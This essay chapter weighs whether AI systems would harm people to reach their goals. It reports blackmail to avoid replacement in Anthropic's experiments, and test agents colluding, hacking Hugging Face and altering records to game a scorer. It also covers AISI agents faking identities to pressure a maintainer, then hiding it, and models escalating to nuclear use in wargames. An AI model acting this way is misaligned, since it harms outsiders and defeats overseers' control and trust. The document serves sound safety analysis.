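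The combination of an AI and a person who wants everyone dead is dangerous because the AI could do work for which that person now needs accomplices, and it would not need to share the person's beliefs. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, omnicidal terrorists rehearse their attack with AI systems in a simulated world until they have solved every problem.

If the AI is obedient, the man's motive determines whether any substitute for the deaths is acceptable. The AI kills to carry out his wishes, so it would stop if he changed his mind, and perhaps if the police captured him and gave it new orders. Offering the AI computing power or territory would achieve nothing, because it has no goal of its own that these would serve. Whatever makes him hard to dissuade therefore makes the AI hard to dissuade too, even though it doesn't hate anyone.

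If someone trains an AI to want human deaths for their own sake, the AI would have a terminal motive for omnicide in the full sense. It would act on that motive even if its maker repented the next day, and it could try to kill him along with everyone else. Killing him or changing his mind would therefore not stop it.

A terrorist who tried to build an AI that wanted everyone dead might not succeed. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that terrorists could ignore alignment research and build an AI without safeguards. But an AI that did not reliably adopt its maker's goals might not adopt the goal of killing everyone either. It could pretend to share the terrorist's aim while he gave it equipment, then seize power for some purpose of its own and leave the survivors alone once they could not interfere. To be sure that it would kill every survivor, the terrorist would have to solve much the same problem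 as a developer who wants an AI to be kind. Fine-tuning a model to be malicious would be easier, but the evidence so far suggests that the resulting model would contradict itself about what it wants.

An AI that only obeys a human attacker could be just as dangerous as one that shares his goal, if it took orders from nobody else and treated his last order as final. A man who expects to die in the attack might well set it up this way. After his death, the AI would still be killing only because he had told it to, but nobody else could call off the attack or accept a substitute for it.

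## What AI systems have done when harm served their goal

No AI system is known to have tried to kill large numbers of people as a means to another goal. But AI systems have caused smaller harms to achieve their goals, first in experiments and then, in July 2026, in attacks on real companies and people. These cases are the closest available evidence of how an AI with an instrumental motive behaves. They are most informative when the AI had other options, because otherwise its choice doesn't reveal a preference.

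### Blackmail at a fictional company

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that the model would soon go offline and be replaced, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. *Agentic Misalignment*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes this account from the report that Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic later tested 16 models and stressed that the problem was not unique to its own models.

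TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes an Anthropic study that gave models control of an email account at a simulated company. Under enough pressure, leading models chose harmful actions, either to achieve their goals or to keep themselves running. Anthropic called this agentic misalignment.

The blackmail was a means to an end. A model that wanted to hurt the engineer could have revealed the affair, but Claude threatened to reveal it unless the engineer called off the replacement. Carrying out the threat would also have used up Claude's leverage. This is the same kind of coercion as a threat against a government, on a far smaller scale.

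However, the experimenters gave the model both a motive and a way to do harm. The emails contained a damaging secret about the person who stood in the model's way, and a model trained on many thrillers might take that as a cue. Anthropic also wrote a more extreme and even more contrived scenario, in which a model could leave an executive to die, and some models did so. This was the closest any of these experiments came to killing as a means to an end, but the researchers had designed the scenario so that one man's death would solve the model's whole problem.

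All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and developers have released several generations since. If a newer model behaved well in the same scenario, that would be only mildly reassuring, because the experiment is famous and the model could have learned to recognize it without becoming less willing to coerce people in other situations.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to attack a program using one specified flaw. By one estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into that way.

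*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' motives. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, which the investigators describe as highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

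The agents mostly wanted to find out how OpenAI would score their work. They hoped records at Hugging Face would help them trick the scoring program into passing them on impossible tasks. The investigators had another AI classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, and most gave several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or getting access to it | 97 |
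| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, so the exact numbers may be wrong. Still, the agents acted because Hugging Face had something they thought they could use, and none of the reasons is a wish to harm the company.

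The agents had already worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but they held them back because they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify anyone who had found an answer in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI used no such scorer, so hundreds of agents attacked a real company because of a mistaken belief. An AI with an instrumental motive responds to facts, but this helps only if it has the facts right. If someone had told the agents how the scoring worked, they would have lost their main reason for the attack, although they would presumably have cheated on the test instead.

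At least one agent seems to have lost interest in the attack once it stopped looking useful. This agent had coordinated much of the earlier cheating, and it hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it had to break. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it seems to have given the attack little attention after that. A rogue that wanted to damage Hugging Face for its own sake would have had no reason to lose interest at that point.

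### Agents that gave themselves up

What the agents did also bears on whether an instrumentally motivated AI needs to survive. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, or end their run, so that others could learn from the result. One was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it did. Another hesitated because it had a large budget left, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

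The agents that volunteered often had little to lose, since many believed they had already spoiled their chances or had little time left. Even so, their sacrifices support the idea that an AI without a survival instinct may readily give itself up if something else will carry on its work. Threatening to shut down one agent would have done little to deter this group. The investigators note that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances, which may explain part of this behaviour.

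### Scruples that rarely changed anything

Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at that stage joined in anyway. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its intended scope, but continued because the task was impossible and its "peers [were] doing it".

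Thorstad's test, in which GPT-4o refused to give people tumours, could not show whether an AI that knows what is right would do it. The Hugging Face agents often identified the moral problem and then carried on anyway. But hacking a company is far less serious than giving people cancer, so Thorstad could still be right that an AI would stop well before causing a catastrophe.

The agents' scruples sometimes affected what they did. The investigators describe one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another could have shut down or deleted some of Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to because of the "huge ethical risks", but it kept using its illegitimate access. A third proposed to the others that it email a real researcher to ask for a dataset. One of them vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the third agent obeyed.

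The agents in these episodes seem to have had the small motive to spare people that Greenblatt considers likely after a takeover. They held back when doing so required little of them, since deleting the machines would not have improved their scores and there were other ways to look for data. They seldom held back when they thought the attack would help. A decision not to send an email is weak evidence about whether humanity would survive, but it is a real example of an AI refraining from a harm it could have done.

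No agent reported the attack to a person, and the investigators found only three to six that considered raising the alarm about other agents' misconduct. Yet the agents showed little sign of the long-term deception that a patient AI would need. They worked hard to fool automated checks, and altered parts of about 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined, but they rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. Their aims seem to have extended only to the end of the test.

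The investigation had serious limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, and a reader quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticizes the company for claiming an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The investigators say they disclosed any important removals. Most relevant here, the agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done more severe harm in other circumstances. One investigator calls the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity.

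### Fake identities and a maintainer who refused

Later the same month, agents also acted against real people during tests at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

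In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent decided it could solve its challenge by getting malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

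This was milder than blackmail. AISI's account describes deception and social pressure but no threat to hurt the maintainer, so it doesn't fit the definition of coercion. The agent was trying to get an approval that only a person could give, so it had much more to gain from persuading someone than from killing them.

AISI thinks the agents did all this to complete their task. In some runs, a faulty instruction had led the agent to believe that nobody could solve the challenge within the rules, so it had no permitted alternative that would have worked. In other runs, the agent had what it needed to solve the challenge properly but broke the rules anyway. A harmless alternative therefore does not always keep an agent within the rules, because the agent also has to notice it and prefer it to whatever else it has thought of.

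According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it is "uncertain to what extent" the agent recognized that the maintainer was real. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, allowed internet access, and given no specific instruction against deceiving people. If the agent thought everyone it met was part of the exercise, it showed much less disregard for people than if it knew the maintainer was real, though the maintainer faced the same pressure either way.

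### Language models in charge of nuclear weapons

None of these agents had anything like the power to kill a population. The nearest evidence on how AI systems choose whether to use such power comes from a set of fictional nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

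On every turn, each leader assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action, and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender through protests and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. A leader won by gaining enough territory or by being ahead when time ran out.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that could destroy the enemy's homeland. Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

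| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 per cent | 64 per cent | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 per cent | 29 per cent | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 per cent | 36 per cent | Twice, by accident |

The accidents came from a rule that occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more violent one, to imitate the confusion of war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a wider nuclear campaign before one of its all-out wars and a final nuclear warning before the other. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 such accidents and objects that Payne's totals for the models include them. This is a fair complaint about the table, because an accident could turn a threat into an attack. But Payne says that both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars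 were accidental, and the rule doesn't explain Gemini's, which was deliberate.

The models generally discussed nuclear weapons as a means of winning, as one would expect from an instrumental motive. Gemini once threatened to launch everything at the enemy's cities and declared, "we either win together or perish together". GPT-5.2 tried to confine its strikes to military targets even when desperate. Claude repeatedly threatened strategic attack but never carried one out. The three systems had the same formal objective but differed considerably in how many people they were prepared to kill for it, so we can't predict how far an AI would go just from knowing that its motive is instrumental.

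### Deadlines and failed threats

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when it faced a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model, while with one it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games. This fits the earlier argument that an AI with little to lose by waiting may hold back, but may gamble once it expects to lose everything. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the games with deadlines also involved different crises, which may themselves have made the model more aggressive.

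In the games, coercion was also a poor substitute for violence, and leaders who would have preferred obedience often got war instead. After 268 nuclear moves, which included both threats and strikes, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time, and only 18 per cent when the move was at least as severe as a tactical strike. More often, the opponent escalated in turn. When Claude played itself, each side had good reason to believe the other's threats, and they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

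No leader ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even the smallest. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may make surrender harder for a model to learn than escalation. The rules of the game may explain it more simply. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, so backing down tended to lose territory. The conditions for victory also didn't include the number of deaths, so a model trying to win had little reason to spare anyone unless it had a reason from outside the game.

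### How much of it was acting

Payne gave the leaders different personalities. One was cautious and worried about looking weak. The other was unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take great risks, and had a doctrine of massive retaliation. Gemini was playing the second leader when it threatened to perish together with its enemy, so the threat roughly fit the role it had been given.

Payne answers the objection that the historical setting determined the results by noting that every model played both sides and kept its own style. This is good evidence that the models differed from one another, but it does not show that any of them would behave this way outside a war game. Three actors can play the same general very differently without any of them wanting a war.

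Two wargame specialists, writing in War on the Rocks, call it a "category error" to treat games between language models as wargames, because they see wargames as a way to study how humans think rather than a search for the best strategy. Their objection matters for predicting what presidents would do, but it matters less here, where the subject is the AI's choices. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy expert, raises a more troubling problem for this purpose. He told New Scientist that AI models may not understand "stakes" as people do, according to Slashdot's *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations* (2026). If a city is only a word to a model, the model's readiness to destroy one in a game may reveal little about any preference.

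The results may also depend on details unrelated to motive. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English, and raises the question of whether models might be more restrained in languages with different cultural associations. It also cites a 2024 study that compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their answers, which makes those answers a weak basis for forecasting what an AI would do with real power.

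### Why a clean record proves so little

Agents hacked a company and deceived strangers but never tried to kill anyone. This is little reassurance, because killing would not have helped them. It would not have revealed how OpenAI scored a test, and killing a maintainer would not have gotten code approved. So an AI that would never kill and an AI that would kill whenever doing so served its goal would have behaved identically.

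Suppose an AI would attempt mass killing in a fraction p of the situations where it was both possible and useful. The chance that it makes no attempt in n such situations is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 5 per cent, the chance of no attempt in 100 situations would be about 0.6 per cent, so a clean record would be strong evidence that p was lower. But nobody has identified such a situation in any of AISI's 122 runs. If there were none, a clean record was certain whatever the value of p, so it is not evidence that p is low.

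By the same reasoning, we should be cautious about treating these incidents as a preview of extinction. They show that some AI systems will knowingly harm outsiders to complete a task, which makes it harder to argue that a capable AI would be too well-behaved to use harmful means at all. But we can't infer from them how such systems would act if completing a task meant killing a billion people. The agents that refused to delete machines or write to a stranger are evidence of some restraint, but nobody has tested whether it would hold if the reward were much larger.

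The known incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. They involve agents with short, often impossible tasks, in tests where people had removed some of the usual safeguards, and they were discovered because the agents acted conspicuously. An AI that planned to wait years until it could win would not draw attention this way. A more capable system might also choose differently, because it might find harmless solutions that these agents missed or gain options that they never had.

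A better experiment would offer an AI several ways to win and vary the value of each. In a modified version of Payne's game, for instance, a leader might have a 50 per cent chance of winning the prize if it spared the enemy's population and a 60 per cent chance if it killed them, the same odds used earlier. Killing would then have the higher expected value only if it destroyed less than a sixth of the prize. A model that still spared people when killing would destroy only 5 per cent of the prize would be giving up an expected 7 per cent of it for their sake (0.6 × 0.95 − 0.5). Repeating the choice at different values would show roughly how much the model would give up to avoid mass death, and whether it preferred threats or patience when those offered the same expected gain. However, a model that recognized the scenario as a game might spare everybody, or nobody, for that reason alone.
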